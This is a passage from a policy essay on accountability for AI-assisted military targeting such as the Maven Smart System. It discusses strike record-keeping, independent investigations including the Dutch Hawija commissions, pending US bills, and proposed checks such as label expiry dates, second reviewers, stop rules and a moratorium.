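A record also can't show why a model produced a particular output. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls AI planning software a black box. But if the military keeps the old model and its inputs, investigators can run it again without the 2014 label and see whether the output changes. Language models may give a different answer each time, so the record has to include the exact question and the text staff read.

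The software entry should name the models used within Maven, because the platform combines models from several suppliers. Just Security describes a sworn declaration from June 2026 in which the Pentagon's AI chief stated that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven's work on 2,000 targets in Iran. The Pentagon could therefore identify which AI contributed to a set of strikes, at least in 2026. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, questions whether the Pentagon always has the data it needs to monitor such systems, since companies own many of them. Contracts would have to give the military the right to keep logs and old versions of the software.

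Records need to last for decades, because the Pentagon took seven years to accept the death of the boy at El Buur. A sensible minimum is 25 years, when most classified American records come up for automatic declassification. Limited storage is a poor reason to delete video earlier. At five megabits a second, the eight hours of filming before the Kabul strike would take up about 18 gigabytes. The same amount for each of the 13,000 targets in Iran would be 234,000 gigabytes, or about ten large hard drives. Even if military video takes ten times as much space, storing it would probably cost less than one Tomahawk missile.

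Investigators, inspectors general and cleared members of the defence committees should be able to read the whole record. Families and the public could get a summary of what the attackers thought they were hitting, what went wrong and whether software was involved, without intercepts or the names of junior staff. The command shouldn't hold the only copy or be able to change an entry without leaving a trace.

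Such a record would have helped most in al-Rawi's case. The strike number would have connected his death to a target file, and the software entry would have shown whether the file began with a Maven detection. At Minab, the record would have drawn attention to the age of the building label and to any warning that a commander dismissed. But the analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system, so the investigator would have had to look beyond the strike record to find it. In Kabul, an empty entry for aid offices would have shown within a day what the team hadn't checked. The record would have done less to reveal the children's presence, because the military already had footage of them while it was still defending the strike.

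Staff who approve hundreds of targets a day may object that they have no time for this. Software can store most of the entries by itself, and only the objections and reasons need a person. At two minutes per target, the campaign against Iran would have required:

340 targets a day × 2 minutes = 680 minutes

That is about 11 hours, or one extra person per day for the whole campaign. Reading the records takes longer, but a random sample would catch a common error. Suppose 2 percent of 13,000 strikes relied on an outdated label, and investigators examine 130 of them. The chance that they find at least one such strike is:

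1 − 0.98^130 ≈ 0.93

At 40 hours per strike, this would keep about three people busy for a year. It would also cover strikes that no relative had reported. The investigators would have to compare each label with new evidence, or they would repeat the mistake of the reviewers who kept revalidating the school.

### Record-keeping in current rules and bills

Current rules require very little of this. The Pentagon's 2023 instruction on civilian harm doesn't require reviewers to record the software behind a strike, and the label marking some intelligence products as machine-made doesn't show who relied on them. The department's Directive 3000.09 focuses on autonomous weapons, not software like Maven.

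In 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill classes lethal targeting as a "high-consequence" use of AI, according to her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026). The House and Senate also each have their own version of the annual defence bill.

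| Proposal | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly's bill | Keeping records of targeting decisions | In committee since June 2026 |
| Gillibrand's bill | Documentation and audits of high-consequence AI; notice to Congress, sometimes delayed | In committee since June 2026 |
| Schiff's bill | A commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements; a store of incidents and failures | In committee since June 2026 |
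| Senate defence bill | A central store of failures of autonomous weapons and military AI | Passed committee in June 2026 |
| House defence bill | A reporting programme for AI incidents and weaknesses; a wider Directive 3000.09 | Passed the House in July 2026 |

The House's change to Directive 3000.09 is the most relevant to Maven. It would extend the policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development. The new policy would have to address auditability and traceability. Clark called this a "big change". Kelly's bill has the most direct clause on records, but its official title mentions only autonomous weapons, so it may not cover a platform whose users formally make the decision.

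The AI incident databases would probably have missed all three strikes. Maven played no part in Kabul, and nobody has shown that it malfunctioned in al-Qaim. At Minab, the reported problem was that staff relied on Maven too much, and a system that logs only technical failures might not record that. Just Security found that few of the Senate bills specifically require reports on civilian harm or overreliance by users, and that none deals with reviews after a strike. Adding civilian harm and overreliance to the definition of an incident would be a small change to the text and make the databases much more useful.

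None of these provisions was law by mid-October. The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the committee's draft. Negotiators usually settle on a compromise that both chambers pass in December or January.

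The separate bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Gillibrand's bill had no co-sponsors when she announced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

### Who should investigate

Larry Lewis suggested in Just Security that investigators should come from outside the chain of command and include experts on civilian harm. He had never seen an investigation of a specific case that included such an expert.

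The Pentagon chose outside investigators for both Kabul and Minab, but that isn't enough on its own. It matters at least as much who sets the investigators' questions and who can publish their answers.

A civilian-harm specialist would probably have recognised the Kabul strike as a familiar kind of misidentification. Investigating Al-Rawi's case also required someone who knew to ask for software logs and could read them.

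The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent than an officer appointed by a commander. The office reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense, and it can examine a whole programme. In May 2026 it published a report on the department's work to prevent civilian harm. Amnesty International USA's *Inspector General’s Report Finds Pentagon Is Violating U.S. Law* (2026) says this report confirms that the administration's cuts break the law. Congress had required by law that the Pentagon have a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and a defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the administration couldn't close it unless the law changed.

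This kind of inquiry suits Lewis's argument because it can find an institution at fault without blaming a drone crew. An inspector general who audited the targeting database might have discovered years before Minab that analysts' corrections weren't reaching it. But the Secretary of Defense can block an inquiry to protect operational plans or intelligence if he tells Congress. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Donald Trump did in January 2025. The office's evaluation of the Kabul strike is still classified, so the public can't learn from it.

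Congressional committees can also investigate, and can subpoena documents and witnesses. Gillibrand demanded a bipartisan investigation of Minab that would cover any role AI may have played, according to WLEA, a New York radio station. But the majority party decides what committees investigate, and in 2026 the president's party controlled both chambers.

### The air-accident model

A standing board could investigate strikes the way other boards investigate plane crashes. Under the international rules for civil aviation, accident investigations exist to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board establishes what happened, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't fine or prosecute anyone. The transport department must reply to each recommendation. People who sue for damages after a crash can't use the board's report as evidence.

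This separation is meant to encourage candour. An analyst who approved a target after five seconds is more likely to admit it if the admission can't end their career. If the same interview could lead to a court martial, a lawyer would advise the analyst to say as little as possible.

After a serious aircraft crash, the US Air Force runs two investigations to keep learning separate from punishment. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality and uses their statements only to prevent accidents. A second board gathers evidence for a public report, which can support discipline or a lawsuit. The boards share physical evidence, such as flight data, but the second board has to interview the witnesses again. Strikes could be investigated the same way, with both boards receiving the video and the strike record while what people told the safety board stays protected.

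The comparison with aviation is limited because everyone involved in a flight wants it to land safely, while a strike is meant to kill. A strike board would therefore have to separate mistakes from harm that a commander knowingly accepted. Families may also see confidential interviews as a way to shield the people responsible. Aviation boards address part of this problem by letting criminal investigators take over when a crash looks deliberate. A strike board would need the same rule for suspected war crimes, but it would be harder to apply because recklessness is less obvious than a hijacking.

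A safety board's findings can still have serious consequences for people in power. The Dutch Safety Board examined a mortar accident that killed two Dutch soldiers in Mali in 2016. The defence minister resigned after the board published its report in 2017.

For Minab, the greatest advantage of a strike board would have been speed. The American transport board usually publishes the basic facts of a crash within about 30 days, and it can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes investigating. On that schedule, a strike board would have published the basic facts by the end of March 2026 and could have told targeting teams to recheck old entries during the war. It might also have linked Kabul to earlier cases, since a standing body would know more about them than a general who investigates once. Al-Rawi's death would have reached the board only if relatives or groups like Airwars could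 refer cases to it directly.

### The Dutch commission on Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where Islamic State made car bombs. The explosives inside blew up and devastated the surrounding neighbourhood. The Dutch government says at least 70 civilians died. *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents*, published by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, puts the number at 85 or more. The case predates Maven, but it shows how an independent inquiry can struggle to get evidence from the ministry it is examining.

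The Dutch government didn't tell parliament in detail what had happened until November 2019. A year later, after a parliamentary motion, the defence minister set up a commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. According to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025), the commission had to establish how the strike came to cause civilian casualties and what the country should learn from it.

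The commission's members were independent but had weak powers. Because a minister had appointed the commission, it couldn't summon witnesses or question them under oath, as a Dutch parliamentary inquiry can. It also depended on the ministry to find documents and video. Airwars cites a report by the broadcaster NOS that two of the three members could no longer work on the inquiry regularly, and that the ministry was reluctant to let members visit Hawija because of the danger. The commission took more than four years to report.

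The commission's report of January 2025 was nevertheless severe. According to Just Security, it found that the Dutch had carried out the strike without any intelligence of their own and couldn't verify what the Americans told them. *Motie over politieke afronding Hawija-dossier en bijbehorende verantwoording* (Nordkamp and Van Baarle, 2025), a parliamentary motion, summarises another finding, that the cabinet had repeatedly given parliament wrong, incomplete and late information. PAX reports that the commission also called Dutch compensation "too little, too late". In March the government apologised for the harm and for misinforming parliament.

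Less than two weeks after the apology, the ministry announced that it had found video from a Dutch F-16 that flew over Hawija the morning after the strike. The ministry had previously told the commission that this footage had been overwritten. The commission saw the footage on 31 March, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Reactie Commissie Sorgdrager F-16 videobeelden Hawija* (2025), and later reopened its inquiry.

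*Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Netherlands Ministry of Defence, gives the conclusions of a second commission, under Harm Brouwer, which investigated the missing footage. The original video had been in the mission's archives at two air bases, Leeuwarden and Volkel, throughout the first inquiry. Fragments were also in a compilation that the ministry had given to the Sorgdrager commission, but nobody had recognised them. Brouwer found no sign that anyone had hidden the footage on purpose. He blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and confusion over terms.

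The originals didn't reach The Hague until February 2024, so the ministry's headquarters seems to have had them for most of the year before the commission reported. That is hard to excuse, even without bad intent. An American commission with the same powers would have to rely on the Pentagon to find the 2019 note about Minab or the Maven logs, and could get the same wrong answer. It would need its own staff to search the archives, and a common strike number would make their work much easier.

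Brouwer concluded that the footage had limited military value because American drones had taken better pictures. But it helped Sorgdrager's commission make its account more precise. Officials had shown the compilation to the defence minister on 9 June 2015, six days after the strike. In January 2026 the commission added that it must have been clear to everyone present that civilian deaths were extremely likely. The minister should have told parliament in confidence.

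The commission also thought that the Dutch commander should have mentioned possible civilian casualties in his written mission report. The ministry then asked three outsiders to examine his conduct, and they cleared him. He had phoned the ministry within hours to say that civilians might have died. He left this out of the report because Dutch practice was to write down only what someone had observed. The investigators checked more than 500 such reports and found a suspicion of civilian casualties in only one.

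This is close to what Lewis means by hidden negligence. The commander filled in the form as everyone else did, and the form made it almost impossible for later readers to see what people had suspected. A strike record needs a separate place for suspicions, or an empty entry will look like evidence that no civilians died.

The commander's case also shows the danger of mixing learning with blame. The commission's task was to explain the casualties and draw lessons, but it judged one officer's truthfulness, which had personal consequences for him. An accident board would have asked why the form omitted the suspicion, and would have recommended a better form.

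The inquiries produced some changes. The ministry now has a public contact point for reports of civilian harm and a permanent office to support outside investigators, and an inspectorate is examining the ministry's mission archives. The commission wanted the ministry to specify in writing what missions must archive.

### Disclosure to legislatures

Since 2020 the Dutch defence ministry has had to tell parliament within a week of opening an internal inquiry into suspected civilian casualties. It has done so for a 2016 strike in Mosul. A similar American rule would have required the Pentagon to notify Congress soon after it began the Minab inquiry, but not to hand over the findings.

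The United States relies more on its annual casualty report. The Pentagon must by law send it to Congress by 1 May each year, but the report for 2025 came out in late August, as Zahn notes. Even if it were published on time, it would be too slow to correct mistakes during a war. The deaths at Minab would first appear in the report due in May 2027, 14 months after the strike.

Congress could require the report to give three more facts about each accepted case: what the attackers thought they were hitting, what kind of error occurred, and whether software helped to select the target. These facts would have revealed the mistaken label at Minab and shown whether AI contributed to al-Rawi's death. They would have added less for Kabul, because the Pentagon had already described the error. Congress could also ask for the total number of strikes with and without AI support, which analysts need to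 calculate rates.

Members of Congress have mostly asked for information without being able to demand it. More than 120 of them pressed for disclosure in a joint letter in 2026, but the Pentagon didn't have to comply. The hearing of 16 September had a similar weakness. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, all from advocacy groups, research institutes or universities, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. Oliverio reported their warning that human approval may not be enough to control AI-supported decisions, but the witnesses couldn't say what Central Command's logs contained.

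In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) have since written questions about AI targeting for lawmakers to ask defence officials. Good questions will achieve more if the committee asking them can subpoena answers or withhold funding until officials respond.

The Pentagon's most serious objection to wider disclosure is secrecy. An enemy who knew which features Maven detects, or what score flags a truck for an analyst, could disguise rocket launchers or make a school bus look like a rocket launcher. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but he also warned against controls that constrain the technology unnecessarily.

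These are good reasons to withhold technical details from the public, but weaker reasons to withhold them from members of Congress with clearance. Sorgdrager's commission made the same distinction when it said the minister should have informed parliament confidentially. Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon delay some notices to Congress when immediate disclosure could endanger national security. The Dutch ministry now checks before, during and after a mission whether it can release more, so that information doesn't stay secret only because nobody has reconsidered it. At Minab, publishing the age of the school's label would give Iran very little it could use, though publishing a list of other equally old entries might give it more.

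## Proposals to restrict or check AI in targeting

Strike records and outside investigators can only explain an attack after it has happened. Other proposals would prevent some attacks. They range from setting expiry dates for building labels to halting the use of AI to choose targets. The mildest would keep Maven running but require someone to check its data.

### Checks before a strike

Each entry in the targeting database would have an expiry date. The entry would show when someone last confirmed it with new evidence, and after a set period the Maven Smart System would block the building from being added to a strike list. American rules already limit the age of the images used to estimate civilian harm, and this proposal would apply a similar limit to the label that describes what a building is for.

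One time limit for every target would waste effort. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, separates things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from things that are military only because of how someone uses them. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily, then returns to carrying passengers. The ICRC wants to use this distinction to limit autonomous weapons. It would also be a sensible basis for expiry dates, because a building on the edge of a base can become a school, whereas a warship is military by nature.

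The cost would be modest. Suppose the database holds 20,000 buildings of the changeable kind, and an analyst spends half an hour a year on each:

20,000 × 0.5 = 10,000 hours

That is about six full-time jobs. Reviewers would probably renew the date without looking at anything new, as they seem to have done with the Minab school. Commanders also reportedly ignored warnings about old data before the strike on the school, so a warning isn't enough. An expired entry would have to block the strike unless a named senior officer overrode it. Commanders in a hurry might override hundreds of entries at once, but investigators would know who had overridden them.

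Software could also compare every target with maps of schools, hospitals and aid offices. Devitt, Larry Lewis and colleagues propose the most ambitious version of this idea, a network on which hospitals, aid groups and armed forces would report the positions of protected people and places in a standard message format called Whiteflag. A blockchain, a shared log that no participant can secretly alter, would store the messages. Software would weigh reports from different sources against each other and alert targeting staff. The US aid agency USAID was developing a similar system, but the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025.

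The hospitals that US forces attacked in Afghanistan and the Saudi-led coalition attacked in Yemen were on no-strike lists, but staff may not check a list properly when they have only minutes. The proposed automatic comparison takes almost no time, so it would help most in hasty strikes.

A shared network has its own problems. Communications often fail in war zones. The log can prove who sent a message but not that the message is true, so an armed group could register a rocket store as a clinic. An attacker who wanted to hit hospitals could use the map to find them. Devitt and colleagues themselves cite evidence that Russia and Syria have deliberately attacked medical sites. Aid groups would therefore need good reasons to trust every army on the network.

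The United States could get part of the benefit on its own by comparing its targets with public maps, business listings and websites. The Minab school appeared in such sources. But this check could produce too many alerts. In a city, 400 of 1,000 targets might lie within a few hundred metres of a school, while only two are schools themselves. Staff who dismiss 398 alerts will probably dismiss the other two. The software should give a separate, stronger warning when the target itself is listed as a school.

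CNA, formerly known as the Center for Naval Analyses, has proposed having software look for civilians as well as targets. Its 2022 study *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* suggests programs that would:

- warn a crew when people enter the area around a target
- notice changes since staff estimated the civilian harm
- warn when a crew may be following the wrong vehicle
- recognise protective symbols such as the red cross

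A program that watches for civilians might have helped in Kabul, where the crew overlooked a child on the screen. But such a program can miss civilians too, and staff may treat the lack of a warning as proof that no civilians are there. Devitt gives one reason why it might miss them, which is that software will be worse at recognising protected objects if engineers spend most of their time labelling military targets. Any such program, including the check that Palantir added to Maven, therefore needs tests on civilian sites in particular.

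A second reviewer who hasn't seen the software's recommendation would be more expensive. Devitt describes a medical model that learned to predict severe COVID from scans partly by detecting whether the patient was lying down, because the sickest patients usually were. A doctor who sees the model's warning first may look for signs of illness to match it, and is less likely to notice that the patient is fine than one who reads the scan first. Many European breast-screening programmes already have two radiologists read each scan independently.

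To see what independence is worth, suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong and the first reviewer misses half of them. A second reviewer who knows that the software and a colleague have both approved the target might miss nine in ten of the remaining errors, while one who starts fresh misses half:

second reviewer sees the recommendation: 20 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9

second reviewer doesn't: 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5

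The advantage disappears if both reviewers rely on the same outdated label. The second reviewer should therefore have to identify the building from recent images and the original reports. At half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 42 people. A force could save time by reserving this check for people and buildings, since a second opinion on a runway adds little. The red teams in the Pentagon's 2022 plan had a related job, but a red team already knows the identification it argues against.

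### Minimum standards for human approval

A person already approves each strike in the systems described here, so some reformers want rules about what approval involves. Human Rights Watch argues that the speed and scale of military AI must stay within the "cognitive capacities" of its users. This could mean limiting how many targets one person reviews in a shift, setting a minimum time for each, and giving reviewers real power to refuse.

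At the pace of the Iran campaign, half an hour per target would be affordable:

340 targets a day × 0.5 hours = 170 hours

That is about 14 people on 12-hour shifts. Finding trained people may be harder than finding the money to pay them. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons and its work on the risks of civilian harm.

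Time is a crude standard, though. An analyst may need only seconds to confirm a tank in an open field, and could spend half an hour on a school while reading the same wrong database entry. It would be better to specify what the analyst has to do. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by the law professor Aurel Sari, divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks. For the warehouse where trucks stop at night, they would look like this:

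1. Gather information, such as drone footage and an informant's report.
2. Judge how reliable it is, including whether the informant has been right before.
3. Decide whether the building is a military objective under the law.
4. Confirm that the building in the crosshairs is the one the information describes.

Officers reportedly approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each, often after confirming only that the person was a man. That check covers a small part of the fourth task and none of the others. A reviewer who has to name the informant or date the image will find it harder to approve a target without looking at any evidence, though a checklist can also become a formality.

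Officers can already refuse targets, at least formally, but this power means little if refusing damages their careers or if the next officer approves the same target. Devitt expects the public to blame operators regardless, but argues that people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. Counting refusals is a simple test of whether officers can refuse in practice. If a team approves all of 5,000 proposed targets, either the list had no errors or the officers weren't really able to refuse, and adding a few known errors to the list would show which.

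Experiments suggest that people are bad at resisting wrong advice from a machine. In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, volunteers saw brief images and judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave random advice. When the advice contradicted their judgement, the volunteers reversed it in most cases, including decisions to kill, and their accuracy fell substantially. The setting was artificial and no lives were at stake, so the volunteers had less reason to think hard than a targeting officer would.

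Trained professionals with more time also make this mistake. In a randomised trial reported by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in 2025, doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice. The other received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases and scored about 14 percentage points lower. The correct advice probably raised the first group's scores, so the gap doesn't measure automation bias alone. But it shows that training didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice.

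Neither experiment tested targeting staff, so the percentages can't be applied to Maven. But Holbrook's volunteers formed their own opinion before hearing the robot's, and they still gave it up most of the time. This suggests changing the second-reviewer proposal so that the reviewer submits a decision before seeing the software's, and a third person settles any disagreement.

### The stop rule

In July 2026 the writer Brian Hudson proposed in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Congress require the military to suspend an AI system temporarily after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The suspension would cover missions comparable to the one that caused the harm. Independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the government would have to explain publicly what part the system had played.

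Hudson took the idea from software companies, some of which set an "error budget". When a service fails more often than the agreed limit, its engineers stop releasing new features until they fix the problem. The ICRC has made a milder recommendation that militaries re-test or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality. The legal duty to call off an attack on a civilian target covers only that attack, while the stop rule would apply similar caution to later attacks that use the same tool.

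How much a suspension would disrupt operations depends on which missions count as comparable. Maven supported nearly all US strikes on Iran, so switching it off on the first day of the war would have disrupted the whole campaign, including attacks on missile launchers. Pausing only strikes on buildings with old database entries would have caused much less disruption and dealt with the fault at Minab. Suspending Maven while people kept using the same database would have left that fault in place.

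The rule would probably fail if the military decided when to apply it, so an outside body would need the power to trigger the pause. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that American forces had hit the Minab school, but the government still hasn't formally accepted responsibility. An enemy who learned that civilian deaths lead the military to suspend a useful tool would also have a reason to fabricate evidence of such deaths or put civilians in danger.

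Hudson's trigger would also miss the pattern that worries Lewis, because strikes that kill two or three people at a time may never count as grave harm, however many there are. A rule closer to a real error budget would count mistakes across a campaign. For example, if a force normally misidentifies an average of two targets per 1,000 strikes, the rule could require a pause at five. At the normal error rate, the force would reach five in 1,000 strikes about 5 percent of the time. If the error rate rose fivefold, it would do so about 97 percent of the time. The rule would therefore rarely cause a needless pause and would usually catch a serious decline.

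A stop rule works only if official reviews find the mistakes. If reviews confirm just 38 percent of mistakes, as in the earlier invented example of 100 true reports, the pause would happen only about a third of the time even after targeting had become five times worse. The rule therefore needs better reviews first, or a count of mistakes by investigators outside the command.

### The call for a moratorium

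In June 2026, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, asked governments for an immediate moratorium on using AI, including language models, as "the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states had rules to keep unlawfully gathered or unreliable data out of targeting and to ensure that people make informed decisions at a pace they can manage. The systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The two groups also asked governments to disclose immediately how their forces use AI.

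The argument is mainly that commanders must be able to anticipate what a method of attack will do, but simulations and trials only partly show how AI will behave in a new place. Human Rights Watch says that these systems are now being tested in battle, and that withdrawing a faulty one later doesn't help the people it has already harmed. Maven's models worked in Afghanistan but did badly in the Philippines, which supports the concern about new places but doesn't show that every system is too unreliable to use.

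The word "basis" is ambiguous. An officer who approves a name because Lavender gave it a high score is clearly using AI as the basis for the decision, but an analyst who notices a truck because of a yellow box, then spends an hour checking it against other evidence, may not be. Maven could keep running as a map and search tool under a narrow reading, while a broad one would require the United States to give up most of its uses of Maven. The targeting cell that needed about 20 people with Maven would then need closer to the 2,000 of the Iraq war, or it would have to attack far fewer targets.

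The moratorium could also become permanent without anyone saying so. Engineers can trace which model produced an output, but they often can't explain why a large language model gave a particular answer. Language models may not meet the condition for many years if "explainable" means a full account of the model's reasoning, though some systems could meet it soon if it means that users can see and check the sources behind a summary.

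The moratorium would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a targeting program runs on classified computers, and a government could rename it or describe its output as "points of interest". The moratorium is the most complete answer to the risk, but these difficulties make it the least likely to change what armies do. It also would not stop people from misidentifying targets, as they did in Kabul, where Maven played no part.

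### What the rules on autonomous weapons leave out

Existing law covers decision-support software to some extent, because commanders must take feasible precautions whatever tools they use. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a faster method of attack can't then use lack of time to excuse poor checking. This reading is persuasive, but states haven't clearly accepted it. More specific rules, such as those on testing and human control, deal mainly with autonomous weapons.

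The Pentagon's main policy is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition doesn't cover a strike in which an officer chooses a target from Maven's list and orders an aircraft to attack it, because the officer selected the target.

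The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, use a similar idea. A group of government experts (the GGE) spent three years drafting elements of possible rules on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), describes weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. That wording leaves out decision-support software for the same reason.

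| Text | Key wording | Does it cover software when a person approves each target? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons that select and engage targets | Not under its definition of an autonomous weapon |
| UN draft (December 2025) | Weapons that identify, select and engage | No |
| Senate bill S. 4697 | Weapon systems that identify, select or engage | Possibly |
| House defence bill | AI that supports or materially influences decisions on force | Yes |
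| Proposed moratorium | AI as the basis for targeting decisions | Yes, if people rely on it |

S. 4697, a bill before the U.S. Congress, joins three verbs with "or", so software that only identifies targets would satisfy that part of the text. But the bill also refers to a "weapon system", and the Pentagon could argue that Maven isn't one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to remove that argument by treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. CSIS also wants the armed forces to build such software into their training and tactics, so it isn't trying to slow the technology down. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing categories instead, because people already use "autonomous weapon" for very different things.

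The US definition may change soon, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the update will weaken safety rules and human control. The update could also close the gap by extending the directive to targeting software, as the House bill would.

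The UN experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Just before that, according to an automatic UN transcript, their chair explained that the report's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On this reading, an officer who picks out a particular convoy for a weapon to attack has chosen the targets, but a weapon told to attack trucks still counts as autonomous if it selects which ones.

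On that reading, a future version of Maven that could choose a target and fire a connected weapon by itself might count as autonomous, even if commanders always kept the approval step. A platform that can only recommend targets would remain outside the definition, as would Lavender. The December draft's definition does not depend on how long a person looks at a target, so a 20-second approval can be enough to take a system outside it.

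In its August paper, the ICRC praises draft provisions that would require autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and to undergo realistic tests. Human Rights Watch asks for the same four qualities in targeting software. An army could avoid the stricter rules for autonomous weapons by having a hurried officer approve the software's strikes, even though the officer might change very few decisions.

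At the November talks, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If negotiators keep the experts' definition, even a binding treaty would have little effect on Maven and Lavender. Separate informal UN meetings that began in June 2026 do cover decision-support software, but they have produced no binding rules.

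### The case against restrictions

Speed can save lives on both sides. A rocket crew may fire and leave within minutes, and troops under attack can't wait for a second reviewer. The most direct evidence that speed helps civilians is the replay in which Maven found a shepherd in under a second after an analyst had taken 40 seconds, but this is a single video, chosen afterwards by people who worked on Maven. The British Army says that its experimental targeting system, ASGARD, can cut the process from hours or days to minutes. It presents this as a way to double its lethality, and the claim isn't evidence of fewer mistakes.

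The need for speed also varies with the target. It is a strong reason to skip a long review when a rocket launcher is about to fire, but a weak one when the target is a building that has been on a list for ten years. An exemption for emergencies would still need limits, because troops who expect an attack often misread innocent behaviour as hostile.

Software may also do better than tired staff. Devitt thinks it could eventually judge targets more reliably than people by combining many kinds of data, including data from sensors that detect what people can't see. Most of Lewis's 2,000 incidents involved human error, so there is plenty of room for improvement, but software might not have avoided those errors, many of which came from guessing what someone intended. Maven's published results are mixed, since soldiers beat the older models but newer ones reportedly match people.

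A fairer test would compare the software with analysts at the end of a 12-hour shift. If the software did better, that would be a good reason to let it do more of the searching. It would also be a reason to worry about relying on staff to approve the software's identifications, because people who are too tired to identify a truck are probably too tired to notice when the software misidentifies one.

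The best-supported claim is that rivals won't accept the same limits. About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons in November, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one country can block them. In September, according to a transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons had humanitarian advantages, but offered no evidence for those advantages.

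If these governments reject binding rules on weapons that fire by themselves, they are unlikely to give up software that leaves the final decision to a person. A moratorium would therefore probably bind only the countries that chose to join. How much they would lose depends on the enemy. Against Russia or China, a few minutes' delay could let a missile launcher escape. In Somalia, al-Shabaab has nothing like Maven, so American forces could accept slower targeting with much less risk of falling behind.

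Reciprocity matters least for checks made before a strike. An army that rechecks old target labels, or asks a second analyst to look at a building, chooses targets more accurately and wastes fewer missiles on places with no military value, whether or not its enemies do the same.
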